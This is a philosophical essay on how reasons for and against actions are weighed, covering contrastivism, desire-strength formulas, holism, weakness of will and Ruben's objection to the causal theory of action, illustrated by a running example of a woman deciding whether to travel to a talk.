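The usual picture of weighing reasons also makes it tempting to reduce reasons against an option to reasons for its alternatives. In this picture, each option has its own pan on a scale, which holds the reasons for that option, and the agent must choose the option with the heaviest pan. *Competing Reasons* (Snedegar 2019) shows that this picture is incomplete. Suppose that either of two buttons will get you the same $100, but the second also gives you a painful shock. The reasons for pressing each button are equal, so the scale balances, but you should clearly press the first. The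 easy solution is to treat the shock as an extra reason for pressing the first button.

With two buttons there is only one alternative, but Snedegar's main example, borrowed from Patricia Greenspan, has three options. Suppose Mara is choosing a blue, a red or a green shirt for her talk, and the blue one is boring. Thomas Nagel and Mark Schroeder would say that this is a reason for not wearing it. That is natural if she is only deciding whether to wear the blue shirt. But "not wearing the blue shirt" is not one of her three options, so we still need to know how this reason bears on wearing the red or the green one.

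Snedegar (2018), in *Reasons for and reasons against*, proposes that counting against an option is a relation of its own, not just a matter of favouring the alternatives. Suppose a blue shirt is boring. Its dullness is not a reason for every other shirt, because it is no reason to wear a green shirt that is even more boring. It might be a reason only for some alternative, such as a red shirt, but Snedegar replies that this gets the explanation backwards. If the blue shirt's dullness favours the red one at all, it does so because it counts against the blue one. One could also say that it favours only the less boring alternatives, but he finds such answers unsystematic. On his proposal, a reason for one option competes both with reasons for other options and with reasons against the same option.

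The choice between these views can affect what Mara should wear. Suppose dullness counts 2 against the blue shirt and 3 against the green one, and a stain counts 5 against the red one. A friend gave her the green shirt, which counts 2 in its favour.

| Shirt | Each fault subtracted from the shirt itself | Each fault added to both other shirts | Each fault added only to shirts that are better in that respect |
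|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | −2 | 8 | 8 |
| Green | −1 | 9 | 7 |
| Red | −5 | 5 | 5 |

The green shirt wins by the same margin under the first two methods. But the second absurdly counts the blue shirt's dullness in favour of the green shirt, which is duller. The third method avoids this, but the blue shirt wins because it gets credit for all 3 points of the green shirt's dullness when it is only 1 point less dull. If we counted only that difference, the green shirt would win again, but the weight of a fault would depend on which shirts we were comparing.

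### Reasons for one thing rather than another

Some philosophers accept this dependence and extend it to all reasons. Contrastivism is the view that a consideration is a reason for an action only relative to a set of alternatives. Snedegar (2013), in *Contrastive Reasons and Promotion*, uses an example from Walter Sinnott-Armstrong in which Julia's birthday is a reason to bake her a chocolate cake rather than a meatloaf, but not rather than a lemon cake. A contrastivist can likewise say that the blue shirt's dullness is a reason to wear the red shirt rather than the blue, but not the green rather than the blue.

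The danger is that reasons could then change arbitrarily whenever the alternatives change. If physical exertion is a reason to jog rather than walk and to walk rather than drive, it should also be a reason to jog rather than drive. Snedegar therefore looks for rules that connect one set of alternatives with another, and finds that they differ for reasons for and reasons against. Bill has high blood pressure, which is a reason for him to order fish from a menu of fish, pork and beef. If the pork runs out, it is still a reason to order the fish. His blood pressure is also a reason against ordering the beef, and it remains one if a salad is added to the menu. But if the salad is healthier than the fish, his blood pressure may no longer be a reason to order the fish.

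So a reason for an option should still hold when we remove other options, and a reason against it should still hold when we add them. Snedegar hopes to explain both rules by how well each option promotes an objective, such as Bill's health. If he succeeds, reasons for and against could have a common source and still follow different rules. The difference matters to anyone who deliberates over several days, as Mara might. If the organisers later offer her a video link, the length of the journey still counts against travelling to the talk, but she may need to reconsider her reasons for travelling.

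### Criticism and requirement

For Greenspan, a negative reason is a criticism of an option, and if it goes unanswered, the agent may be required to avoid that option. A positive reason can answer a criticism or make an option worth choosing, but it need not make it wrong to choose something else. The chance to see her colleague makes it sensible for Mara to accept, but she would do nothing wrong by staying at home. If she had promised to speak, declining would break the promise, and she would have to go unless she had a good answer to that criticism. Greenspan uses this asymmetry to explain how moral requirements can rest on reasons even though people aren't required to do something just because they have most reason to do it.

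*Reasons As Evidence Against Ought-Nots* makes a related claim about positive reasons. Stephen Kearns and Daniel Star had proposed that a reason to do something is evidence that one ought to do it. The paper argues that it is only evidence against the claim that one ought *not* to do it. These differ because an action can be merely permissible. In the paper's example, Smith has a disease that can be treated only with a drug containing steroids, but the steroids also cause serious heart problems, and he cares equally about avoiding the disease and the heart problems. The fact that the drug contains steroids is therefore both a reason to take it and a reason not to.

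Suppose Smith first gives a probability of 0.4 to "I ought to take it", 0.4 to "I ought not to take it" and 0.2 to "either is permissible". On Kearns and Star's view, learning about the steroids should raise the first two probabilities, perhaps to 0.45 each, which leaves 0.1 for the third. On the paper's view, it should lower the first two, perhaps to 0.2 each, and raise the third to 0.6. The second result seems better, since nothing Smith has learned requires him to choose either way.

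One objection to Greenspan's approach is that positive reasons sometimes seem to create requirements. Snedegar argues that accounts of reasons based on criticism neglect the competition between reasons for different options. In one of his examples, one action would be mildly pleasant and another would prevent a lot of suffering. Nothing is wrong with the pleasant action in itself, but many people would say you must prevent the suffering.

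Greenspan could reply that leaving people to suffer is a serious criticism of the pleasant action. But this criticism comes entirely from what favours the alternative. If every large benefit can become a criticism of the other options, the asymmetry begins to disappear. If only some can, she needs to explain which. Her view is most convincing for benefits to the agent alone, which people can often give up without doing anything wrong, and less convincing when the benefit would go to someone in great need.

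### One scale or two quantities

The simplest model of a decision gives each option a single number, which attractions and pro-reasons raise and aversions and con-reasons lower. If Mara's wish to see her colleague has a strength of 5 and her dislike of the journey a strength of 3, accepting gets +2. It may not be possible to add and subtract strengths like this, but even if it is, the total leaves something out.

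Pallies gives the example of two party guests. He is strongly attracted to Bill's coming but also slightly averse to it, while he is only mildly attracted to Briti's coming and not averse to it. The two prospects might rank equally for him overall, even though he has mixed feelings only about Bill's coming. Similarly, a total of zero could mean that Mara doesn't care about the trip or that she is badly torn about it.

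A model could keep a signed scale and still record each consideration separately. It would then distinguish Mara's indifference from her conflict, and it could remove the journey from the list if the organisers offered a video link. The shirt example shows only that the model should count a fault as a minus for the option that has it, not as a plus for the others. Such a model is adequate as long as a point against an option always has the same effect as losing a point in its favour.

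Greenspan's view requires more than this. If an unanswered criticism can rule an option out, unrelated attractions may not bring it back, however many there are, so the model needs separate rules for negative and positive reasons. It would also need two rules if people gave more weight to drawbacks when rejecting options than when choosing them, which experiments can test. It is safer to start with two quantities, one for positive reasons and one for negative, because we can subtract one from the other to get the total but can't recover them from the total.

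## How do several desires and aversions add up?

In 1772 the chemist and clergyman Joseph Priestley asked Benjamin Franklin whether he should accept a post with Lord Shelburne. Franklin replied that he knew too little to say what Priestley should decide, but he could tell him how to decide. He thought such choices were hard mainly because people don't have all the reasons for and against in mind at once, so first one set prevails and then another. He himself would divide a sheet of paper into two columns, "Pro" and "Con", and spend three or four days noting down reasons as they occurred to him. Then he estimated their weights and crossed out those that balanced. If one pro seemed equal to one con, he struck out both, and if one pro seemed equal to two cons, he struck out all three. The reasons that remained showed him which side was stronger.

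Franklin called this method "moral or prudential algebra", though he admitted that nobody can weigh reasons as precisely as algebraic quantities. It helps with the alternating appetites that Hobbes described, because a consideration still counts after the person stops thinking about it. It also needs no numbers, only judgements that some reasons are about as weighty as others. But it assumes that a reason's weight doesn't depend on what else is on the list. The letter also gives no rule for reasons that depend on something that may not happen, such as the delay Mara risks.

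### Strength multiplied by probability

Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, gives a rule that includes chance, as part of a theory of intention. The motivational force of a desire is its strength multiplied by the rise in the probability of satisfying it if the agent acts:

force = strength × (probability if she acts − probability if she does not)

The probabilities are the agent's own estimates. Suppose Mara's desire to meet her colleague has a strength of 10. She thinks the chance of meeting her is 0.1 if she stays away and 0.8 if she goes. Going raises the probability by 0.7, so the desire pushes her towards going with a force of 10 × 0.7 = 7.

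Sinhababu says that a desire can also produce force against an action, but he doesn't work through a case with an aversion, so applying the formula to Mara's dislike of the journey is only an illustration. It fits his view, though, because he counts aversions as a subclass of desires. Mara's dislike is then a desire of strength 4 not to make a long journey. Going lowers the probability of satisfying it from 1 to 0, which gives a force of −4. Her total is +3, and she accepts.

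When she hears about the storm, she thinks going would raise her chance of a long delay by 0.4. If her aversion to delays has a strength of 5, this subtracts another 2.

| What Mara wants or dislikes | Strength | Change in its probability if she goes | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting her colleague | 10 | +0.7 | +7 |
| Making the long journey | 4 | +1 | −4 |
| Being delayed by the storm | 5 | +0.4 | −2 |

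The total is now +1, so she still goes. On Sinhababu's theory, a narrow margin is enough for her to go, though one could also take +1 to mean only that she is somewhat more likely to go than not.

The unit is arbitrary, so doubling every strength would change nothing, but the ratios matter. Strengths of 10 and 4 imply that a guaranteed meeting would attract Mara exactly as much as two and a half such journeys would repel her. She may have no idea whether that is true.

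Zero is the dividing line only because declining is Mara's one alternative. Sinhababu (2011), in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, states the general rule that agents do whatever maximises their expected desire satisfaction, the average satisfaction from the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent thinks they are. Going scores 10 × 0.8 − 4 − 2 = 2 and declining scores 10 × 0.1 = 1, so the difference is the +1 in the table. But suppose the organisers offer a video link, and Mara thinks speaking by video would give her a 0.3 chance of arranging to meet her colleague later. The link scores 10 × 0.3 = 3, so she should choose it, even though the forces for and against the trip have not changed.

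The rule also explains why people take gambles they expect to lose. Someone who pays $1 for a 1 per cent chance of $500 does not believe she will win, but the chance is worth $5 to her if she values money in proportion to the amount.

### Counting the same thing twice

Mara could easily count her worry about the storm twice. Perhaps she doesn't mind sitting on a delayed train, and a delay worries her only because she might miss her colleague. Then the storm should lower her chance of the meeting, say from 0.8 to 0.6. The force of her desire falls from 7 to 5, and after she subtracts 4 for the journey, the total is again +1. But if she also enters the delay as a separate aversion, the total is −1 and she stays at home.

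Normative reasons raise the same problem. Cullity, in *Weighing Reasons*, considers a man with three reasons to take his wife to hospital: she has gone into labour, the hospital is a safe place to give birth, and she is relying on him for transport. He would be wrong to add up their weights. Cullity calls these reasons derivative because they get their weight from the larger fact that taking her to hospital is the most convenient way to make sure she gives birth safely. A derivative reason still has weight, but adding it to the weight of the larger fact would count it twice, like adding the weight of a person's arm to the weight of their whole body.

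Desires for the means to an end need similar treatment. Because Mara wants to meet her colleague, she also wants to buy a ticket, catch the train and find the lecture hall. Sinhababu says these desires should not be counted separately, and suggests each has only the force of the desire it comes from. Otherwise a plan would become more attractive just by having more steps.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*, all philosophers reject the idea that the reasons for an option always add up. In one of its examples, heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but rain makes the heat easier to bear, so the two together may be a weaker reason than either alone. The usual response is that heat and rain matter only because they make running miserable, so the runner should estimate how miserable the run would be and count that once.

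This response doesn't cover every case. One reason not to shoot Vic is that it would cause him pain, and another is that it would cause him severe pain. Neither reason seems to derive from the other, but we still can't add them, because they overlap. The encyclopedia therefore describes a more careful rule, under which reasons add up only if they are fundamental and don't overlap, and only if we hold the background conditions fixed and describe the options in enough detail. This rule is plausible but hard to test, because often the best evidence that two reasons overlap is that adding them gives the wrong answer.

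### When one reason changes another

Even if Mara counts everything only once, the weight of one consideration may depend on another. Dancy is the best-known defender of holism, the view that a consideration that counts for an action in one situation can count more, count less, not count at all or even count against it in another. A promise is normally a reason to keep it, but perhaps not if it was made under threat. The fact that someone would enjoy doing something is normally a reason to help him do it, but not if what he enjoys is humiliating people. A person's need for help gives you a stronger reason to help when nobody else is around, and a weaker one when his trouble is entirely his own fault.

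Holists distinguish conditions, which turn a reason on or off, from modifiers, which make it stronger or weaker. The threat is a condition, because it stops the promise from being a reason, and the absence of other helpers is a modifier. Neither has its own weight, so Franklin should not list them in his columns, but he needs to consider them when he estimates the weights of the reasons he does list.

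Holism in this sense doesn't rule out addition. Cullity points out that people also use "holism" for a different claim, that the weight of a whole is not always the sum of the weights of its parts. Physical weight shows that these claims are independent. An object weighs less in space than on Earth, but in either place its weight is the sum of the weights of its parts. If reasons work like this, Mara has to find out how much each reason weighs in her situation, but she can then add up the weights.

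Atomists deny that the weight of a reason varies in this way, at least for the most basic reasons. A classical utilitarian, for example, thinks all reasons derive from happiness, so a promise counts only to the extent that keeping it makes people happier. W. D. Ross recognised several basic duties but gave each a constant weight. Dancy's examples don't settle the matter, because an atomist can say the reasons in them are derivative.

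Holists often point to special relationships. If you can save either your daughter or two other children, it is permissible to save your daughter, and holists say that being her parent strengthens your reason to save her. An atomist could reply that being her parent is a further reason, which you add to the value of her life. As long as holists and atomists get the same total, it is hard to see how this case could decide between the two views.

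The force formula can handle many changes of this kind because it includes beliefs as well as desires. If Mara learns that her colleague has moved away, the trip loses its appeal without any change in what she ultimately wants. Interactions between desires are harder to handle. Suppose Mara's old supervisor will also be at the talk. She would be glad to see either of them alone, with strengths of 10 and 6, but the two have quarrelled, so she would rate an evening with both at −3. If she is certain to meet both, the formula adds these strengths and gives +16.

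We could correct this by adding an aversion of strength 19 to meeting both at once. But ten considerations form 1,013 different groups of two or more. If any of these groups might need its own correction, we could adjust the formula to fit any choice after it was made, but we couldn't use it to predict one. The formula is useful only if most considerations don't interact, or if we can tell beforehand which ones do.

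The weight of a reason can also depend on the alternatives, as contrastivists hold. In a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm, you have promised to meet a friend at a café, and on the way you see a child in a burning building. You can save the child and suffer severe burns, keep your promise, or stand and watch. It seems permissible to stand and watch rather than save the child, because of the burns, but it is not permissible to stand and watch rather than keep your promise. The puzzle is how your reason for standing there can be strong enough to justify not saving the child but too weak to justify breaking the promise, when saving a child's life is a much weightier reason than keeping the promise.

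The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates one answer with numbers. Saving the child counts 100 and keeping the promise 25. Avoiding the burns counts 500 as a reason to watch rather than go in, but 0 as a reason to watch rather than go to the café, because you avoid the burns either way. Sinhababu's formula gives a similar result without a special rule. You are no more likely to avoid burns by watching than by going to the café, so your desire to avoid them, however strong, doesn't motivate you to watch instead of going there.

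### Permission and requirement

However, if avoiding the burns counts 500 and the child's life only 100, a single scale implies that you *must* stay out of the burning building. Most people would say that you may stay out, but that going in would be admirable.

Tucker argues in *The Weight of Reasons* that such cases call for more than one scale. On his view, a reason has a justifying weight, which is how good it is at making an action permissible, and a requiring weight, which is how good it is at making a permissible action required. In his example, someone can spend money on a nice dinner out or do more good by giving it to an effective charity. The pleasure of the dinner makes it permissible to eat out but hardly makes it wrong to give the money away. Self-interested reasons have more justifying weight than requiring weight.

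The encyclopedia applies this idea to the fire. An option is permissible if its justifying weight is at least as great as each alternative's requiring weight.

| Reason | Justifying weight | Requiring weight |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding severe burns | 500 | 5 |
| Saving the child | 100 | 100 |

You may stay outside because 500 is more than 100, and you may go in because 100 is more than 5. A single scale could allow both only if the reasons were exactly equal, and then any extra reason to go in would require you to go in. But if the child were holding a small dog, you would have slightly more reason to go in, and you still wouldn't have to.

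Cullity is not sure that we need two kinds of weight. He considers a man who wants a relaxing afternoon and reads poetry in a hammock, although he would enjoy a bike ride more. Both options seem permissible, but someone who thinks there is only one kind of weight can say that the man ought to have gone for the ride and that staying at home was mildly irrational.

For heroic sacrifices, Cullity suggests that the defender could appeal to incommensurability. In his example, a person choosing how to spend an evening has more reason to eat at Angela's restaurant than at Bernie's, while a Chopin concert is neither more nor less worth choosing than either. No single number for the concert could equal two different numbers for the restaurants, so some reasons don't have exact weights. Cullity thinks we can still make many comparisons. For instance, losing two days to an invitation is twice as strong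 a reason to decline it as losing one. If the child's life and your burns are incommensurable, neither reason is stronger, and you may either save the child or avoid the burns.

This explains why the dog makes no difference, but it less easily explains why going in is *better* than staying outside. If going in is better, there seems to be more reason to do it, and on a single scale you would then have to. A defender of the single scale could deny that the better action always has the weightier reasons, but would then need to say what makes it better. This case is easier to explain with two scales. The hammock case gives less reason to prefer them, because calling that choice slightly irrational is not so strange.

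Tucker's argument is about what reasons permit and require, so it applies to deliberative strength and not directly to motivational force. If Mara goes, her desire has to motivate her to board the train whether or not she thinks she is obliged to go. A model of how she deliberates may therefore need two scales, even if one is enough to explain what motivates her.

Deliberation may also include reasons that aren't weighed against the others. Joseph Raz argued that there are "exclusionary" reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. Suppose you promise your partner that you will spend a bonus with only your daughter's good in mind, and then see an espresso machine you would love to own. Your promise is a reason not to buy the machine *because you would enjoy it*, rather than a reason against buying it, and it doesn't make the machine any less enjoyable. In Franklin's terms,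 you would cross out a pro although no con balanced it. If your daughter is already very happy, the promise may require you to spend the money on her even though there is more reason overall to buy the machine. Raz welcomed this result, while critics think it counts against his theory.

### Acting against one's own judgement

Deliberative strength and motivational force differ most clearly when someone acts against her own judgement. Suppose that on the morning of the trip Mara still judges that going would be better, all things considered, but stays in bed. If she does this intentionally and believes that she could have gone, she shows weakness of will.

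In "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970), Davidson noticed that two plausible principles seem to rule out acting against one's better judgment. The first is that if a person wants to do *x* more than *y* and believes she is free to do either, she will intentionally do *x* if she intentionally does either. The second is that if she judges it would be better to do *x* than *y*, she wants to do *x* more than *y*. Mara judges it better to go than to stay in bed, so by the second principle she wants to go more. By the first, she goes if she intentionally does either. But she has intentionally stayed in bed.

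Davidson kept both principles and looked more closely at the judgement. He compared practical reasoning with reasoning about the weather. A falling barometer makes rain likely, and a red sky in the evening makes it unlikely. Both claims can be true on the same evening because each is relative to a piece of evidence. Neither implies that it will rain or that it won't. In the same way, Mara can judge that going is better in view of her colleague and worse in view of the journey.

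Davidson thought that even a judgement about what is better "all things considered" is conditional, because it is relative to all the reasons the agent has considered. It doesn't logically imply an unconditional judgement that the same action is better, and his two principles apply only to unconditional judgements. Mara can therefore judge that going is better given all her reasons, but judge unconditionally that staying in bed is better. She then wants to stay more than she wants to go, and stays. She hasn't contradicted herself, but she is irrational, because she has broken what Davidson called the principle of continence, that one should do what one judges best on the basis of all available relevant reasons.

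On this solution, Mara's failure occurs between summing up her reasons and drawing a conclusion from them. But the solution implies that nobody ever acts against an unconditional judgement about what is better, and Mele argues in *Irrationality* (1987) that people do. In his example, a boy called Alex agrees to become blood brothers with a friend, which involves cutting his own palm. Alex takes into account his aversion to drawing his own blood and still judges it best to go ahead at once. He intends to cut his hand and moves the knife towards it, but as the blade comes close to his skin, he intentionally stops.

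Alex seems to have done more than sum up his reasons. He had decided to cut his hand and started to do it, and Davidson later identified intentions with unconditional judgements. Davidson could reply that Alex changed his unconditional judgement when he saw the knife so near. This may sometimes happen, but there is no obvious reason why it must always happen. Alex might stop while still thinking it would be better to go on.

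Mele thinks the mistake is in the principle that connects judging with wanting. How strongly a desire moves a person doesn't always match how highly she rates what she desires. If he is right, Mara can judge unconditionally that the meeting matters more than the comfort of her bed and still be moved more by the comfort.

Sinhababu suggests how such a mismatch could arise. He is replying to the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who objects that Humeans cannot explain irrational action. She argues that if people always do what they most want, and doing so is always rational, then nobody can act irrationally. Her example is Howard, who is in his thirties and will not live past fifty without a course of injections. He agrees that a long life is a greater good than avoiding the injections, but he refuses them because they horrify him.

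Sinhababu replies that desires should be measured differently in the two halves of the Humean view. What Howard does depends on the force his desires produce at the moment of choice, while what it is rational for him to do depends on their dispositional strength, which is how strongly he wants things in a lasting way, even while asleep. Seeing or imagining something vividly increases the force of a desire or aversion without changing its dispositional strength. Howard probably pictures the needle much more vividly than he pictures being a happy man of sixty. Similarly, a smoker who wants to quit more than he wants to smoke may avoid smoky rooms because he knows the smell will increase the force of his desire to smoke.

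With Mara's numbers, a small effect would be enough to turn the total negative. If she lies in bed picturing the crowded train, and this raises the force of her aversion to the journey from 4 to 6, her total falls from +1 to −1. She has learned nothing new, and she wants the meeting as much as ever. But Sinhababu adds that a strong, calm desire can still overpower a weaker one that vividness has intensified, which is how he explains people who stick to their resolutions.

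We cannot always tell whether such a person acts against her judgement. Sinhababu describes Susie, who intends to break up with Robert, a charming thief who spends her money on cocaine. She knows exactly how he will plead. When she sees him, she may give in while still thinking that she should leave. Or she may tell herself that he is worth it, in which case her judgement has changed along with her desire. Only the first outcome supports Mele against Davidson, but an observer may not be able to tell which one has occurred.

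Dispositional strength also differs from deliberative strength. *Reflective Efficacy* raises this problem with the case of Al, who is tempted to use up all the energy on a spaceship but also wants to follow the rule that everyone gets an equal share. If both are simply desires, only their strength can decide between them, and the theory can't distinguish a desire's intensity from its authority. Measuring desires when they are calm does not solve this. Mara might have a deep and lasting wish to outshine her colleague and still think it should count for nothing in her decision. Sinhababu could add a desire not to act out of rivalry, but it would prevail only if it were strong enough. The formula could then predict whether rivalry will move her, but it would not represent the fact that she gives it no weight.

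## What does an outweighed reason do?

Mara accepted the invitation because she would meet her colleague and in spite of the long journey. Davidson asked what makes the "because" claim true, but most definitions of a motivating reason leave out considerations like the journey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, describes motivating reasons as those the agent takes to favour and justify her action. Michael Smith defines a motivating reason as a desire and a belief that the action will satisfy it. Mara's dislike of the journey fits neither description, since she believes accepting will frustrate it.

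Dancy wrote that the reasons he finds outweighed are not among his reasons for doing what he did, but that he "was influenced by them". Payton (2014), in *Con-Reasons and the Causal Theory of Action*, argues that a complete explanation has to include them. He imagines deciding whether to keep working on a paper or take a nap. If he works, and we explain this only by his reasons for working, we suggest that he ignored the attractions of the nap. Deciding that way would be irrational, so an explanation that shows his decision to be rational should also mention them.

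To act in spite of a reason, a person must have counted it against acting as well as had it. Mara accepts in spite of the journey because she counted it against accepting. She may also know that the trip will use up a day of her holiday, but if she gives this no thought when she decides, she doesn't accept in spite of losing the day. It is hard to explain what counting a reason against an act consists in when that reason is outweighed.

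### Ruben's argument against the causal theory

David-Hillel Ruben argued in 2009 that the causal theory of action can't explain what an outweighed reason does, and that the theory therefore fails for pro-reasons too. He treats a con-reason as a reason for something the agent doesn't do. Suppose Mara doesn't mind the journey, and the only thing against the trip is the concert at home on the same evening. Since she can't do both, her reason to hear the concert counts against the trip. If she had stayed at home, the concert would have been her pro-reason and the meeting her con-reason. So for Ruben, "pro" and "con" are roles that the same reason can play, depending on what the agent does.

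Ruben's argument starts from Davidson's remark that, if reasons are causes, it is natural to suppose that "the strongest reasons are ...". Ruben takes this to mean that the reason with more deliberative strength causes the action it favours, while the weaker reason does not cause the action it favours. He sets weakness of will aside as an exception. He says that a causal theorist who rejects the principle must explain in some other way why people usually don't act on the weaker reason.

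He then argues that con-reasons must have effects. According to the causal theory, having a reason is a state or event in the agent. If Mara had cared more about the concert, her reason to hear it would have caused her to stay at home, so it would have been a state or event. But a reason can't become a state or event just by gaining weight, so hers must already be one. States and events have effects. Her reason can't cause her to stay at home, because she doesn't stay, so it must cause something else.

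The outweighed reason might change how she accepts. Without the concert she might have replied at once, but now she hesitates. Buridan's ass would be an extreme case of this. A donkey stands between two equally good piles of hay and starves because it has no more reason to go to one than to the other. The example is named after Jean Buridan, a fourteenth-century French philosopher, although Aristotle had already described a man who was equally hungry and thirsty. If the two reasons were causes pulling in opposite directions, they might cancel out and leave the donkey standing still. Real donkeys don't starve this way, but that is weak evidence against opposing causes, since a pencil balanced on its point also falls over even though the forces on it are almost perfectly balanced.

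Ruben accepts that con-reasons sometimes make people hesitate, but he thinks they usually don't. Mara may accept as quickly and firmly as she would have without the concert. Her con-reason might then cause something other than her action, such as later regret, a change in her dispositions, an illness or a brain event she knows nothing about. There would be two separate causal chains, one from the meeting to her acceptance and the other from the concert to, say, her regret. Ruben notes that this picture may not capture the fact that both reasons bear on the same decision, but he doesn't reject it on that ground. He thinks that appealing to brain events would be a major concession, because causal theorists had hoped to explain actions in psychological terms.

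His main objection comes from comparing two situations. He doesn't use numbers, but they make the comparison easier to follow. In the first situation, the meeting has a weight of 7 for Mara and the concert a weight of 4, so she goes on the trip. In the second, the meeting still has a weight of 7, but she has come to see the concert as more important, with a weight of 9, so she stays at home.

This is ordinary deliberation. But in the first situation, a reason with a weight of 7 was enough to cause her to go. She has the same reason with the same weight in the second, so Ruben infers that it should again cause her to go, while the concert should cause her to stay. She can't do both, and he thinks the causal theory gives us no basis for expecting one rather than the other.

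A causal theorist could say that in the second situation the concert blocks the causal chain from the meeting to the trip. Ruben agrees that this is consistent with the theory, but he thinks it misdescribes what such decisions are like. People whose reasons are blocked feel thwarted, as Mara would if the trains stopped running. When she decides that the concert matters more, she does what she most wants and willingly gives up the trip.

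Ruben concludes that weighing reasons doesn't fit a causal model. When we deliberate, we compare how weighty our reasons are. Causation, he says, isn't comparative, because one thing either causes another or doesn't. At least some con-reasons therefore have no place in a causal account of decisions. He extends this to pro-reasons, because it would be very odd if a reason entered the causal order only when it became weighty enough to win.

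He hasn't shown enough to support this last step. Mara's interest in the concert may lead her to look up the date, talk to a friend about it and feel sorry to miss it. It has plenty of effects, even if it doesn't change how she accepts. Comparing the two situations shows at most that we can't understand a reason's *weight* in causal terms. That would be a problem for Davidson, but having a reason could still be a state or event with effects.

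### Scales, forces and orders

The comparison assumes that a reason with the same weight must have the same effect. Weights on a scale show why this is doubtful. If we put 7 kilograms on the left pan and 4 on the right, the left pan goes down. If we replace the 4 kilograms with 9, the left pan goes up, although it still holds 7. The weights are causes in both cases, but the 7 kilograms lowered the left pan only because there was less on the right.

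Ruben says that reasons are only partial causes, which have their effects in the presence of many background conditions, but he thinks this makes no difference to his argument. However, the weight of the competing reason seems to be one of those conditions, and it is what changes between his two situations.

The scale also shows that an all-or-nothing effect can depend on a comparison. The left pan either goes down or doesn't, depending on which load is heavier. So Ruben's argument may fail even if he is right that causation has no degrees, because weight comes in degrees and the strength of a desire could too. Philosophers dispute whether causation itself has degrees. Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, appeals to ordinary questions such as which of two factories contributed more to the pollution of a river. Sartorio takes the other side in *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees*,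 which is concerned with the ethics of war, where some philosophers hold that civilians are not liable to attack because they contribute so little to an unjust threat.

Physical forces suggest a more detailed model. Massin points out in *The Composition of Forces* that many writers have used the way Newtonian forces combine as a model for desires, motives and duties. Suppose two people push a crate from opposite sides, with forces of 7 and 4 units. The crate accelerates as it would under a single force of 3 units. The smaller force affects the crate's motion even though the crate moves against it. It seems to do this without blocking the larger force, since both people are still pushing. If reasons worked this way, a con-reason could affect the action itself without causing the alternative or blocking the pro-reason.

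However, philosophers disagree about what happens when forces combine. If the two pushes together are enough to accelerate the crate, and so is the resultant force of 3, the acceleration seems to have two sufficient causes. Most philosophers who believe in forces avoid this by saying that only the pushes are real or that only the resultant is. If only the resultant is real, then on this analogy neither a con-reason nor a pro-reason has a causal role of its own.

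Massin thinks that the pushes and the resultant are all real, and that the resultant consists of those forces that don't prevent each other from accelerating the body. For the crate, this seems to mean that the smaller push and 4 units of the larger one compress the crate but prevent each other from moving it, while the other 3 units move it. So opposed forces do partly block each other. Dethier (2019), in *Forces in A True and Physical Sense*, replies that we should identify real forces by physical interactions such as pushes and pulls, not by the accelerations that result. On that view, the smaller push is a real force whether or not anything moves in its direction.

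If Massin is right, the analogy brings back the blocking that Ruben rejected. But Ruben rejected it because Mara doesn't feel thwarted when she chooses the concert, which is not very strong evidence against blocking. A cancelled train frustrates her because it keeps her from what she wants most. When one of her desires blocks another, she still gets what she wants most, so we shouldn't expect her to feel frustrated. The causal theorist can also point out that people often do feel torn in such cases.

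In *Causation As Influence* (2000), David Lewis described how one cause can defeat another without blocking it, which he called "trumping". He gave up his earlier view that a defeated cause always has its causal chain cut short. In his example, a major and a sergeant shout orders to their soldiers at the same time, and the soldiers obey the major because he has the higher rank. They hear the sergeant just as clearly, so nothing interrupts his order. If a weightier reason could trump a lighter one in this way, Mara's reason to go to the concert could defeat her reason to meet her colleague without blocking it or reducing its weight.

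Trumping fits Ruben's description of the experience better than forces do, but it explains less. The soldiers follow the major's order because they know the ranks and act on them. Likewise, Mara would choose the concert because she recognises that it is weightier and acts on that, but how she does this is part of what we wanted the causal theory to explain.

Forces are also an imperfect model of choice. If two equal piles of hay lay ahead of the donkey, one to the left and one to the right, two equal forces would move it straight forward between them. Donkeys don't do this, and Mara's wish to be at the concert doesn't make her stop partway to the talk. Her options are all-or-nothing, so a scale that tips one way or the other is a better model than a crate. Still, the scale and the crate both show that two opposed causes can keep their strengths while the result depends on how they compare.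 This answers Ruben's claim that the second situation makes no causal sense, but it doesn't settle whether reasons are causes of this kind.

### What depends on the strength of a reason

Ruben returned to con-reasons in a chapter, *The Causal and Deliberative Strength of Reasons for Action* (2010). Payton, who replies to both works, thinks that causal theorists can reject the principle Ruben takes from Davidson, that if reasons are causes, the strongest reasons are the strongest causes. The fact that bachelors are male does not imply that the tidiest bachelors are the tidiest males, since some married man may be tidier than any bachelor. Davidson's principle is even less secure, because it moves from one property to another. Deliberative strength is how much the agent takes a reason to count for an action, and causal strength is how strongly the reason inclines her to do it.

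Davidson presented his paper on weakness of will as a response to a problem for the causal theory. Payton thinks this was a mistake. The paper's two principles connect judging with wanting and wanting with doing, and neither mentions causes. They come from a theory of practical reasoning on which people always act in light of something that seems good to them. Someone who thinks that reasons are causes can reject that theory and then accept that a reason's deliberative strength can differ from its causal strength, as it does when Howard refuses his injections.

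This gets rid of the principle but doesn't answer Ruben's question of why people usually act on their weightier reasons. The causal theorist could say that both kinds of strength normally depend on how much a person cares about something, and that vividness explains exceptions such as Howard's. That psychological claim is plausible, but it is an addition to the causal theory.

The rest of the dispute is about whether a con-reason can weigh with someone and yet make no difference to what she does. Ruben allows that it often makes a difference. In his version of Buridan's example, the donkey picks the better of two piles of hay, but would have picked it faster if the other had not been there. Causal theorists can accept such cases, because the con-reason affects the timing of the action. But Ruben thinks that in other cases the donkey is so determined to reach the better pile that it would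 have acted in exactly the same way and at the same moment without the other pile. Similarly, a person may consider a weak moral reason against doing something and then do it just as she would have without that reason. If these con-reasons play a part in the decision without affecting the action, they are a problem for the causal theory.

Payton objects that this comes close to assuming what Ruben needs to prove. According to the causal theory, motivating reasons must cause the actions they motivate, not just have some effect such as regret. If a con-reason could help to motivate an action without being one of its causes, that alone would make the theory false, and Ruben wouldn't need to compare two situations. So Ruben needs independent grounds for thinking such cases are possible.

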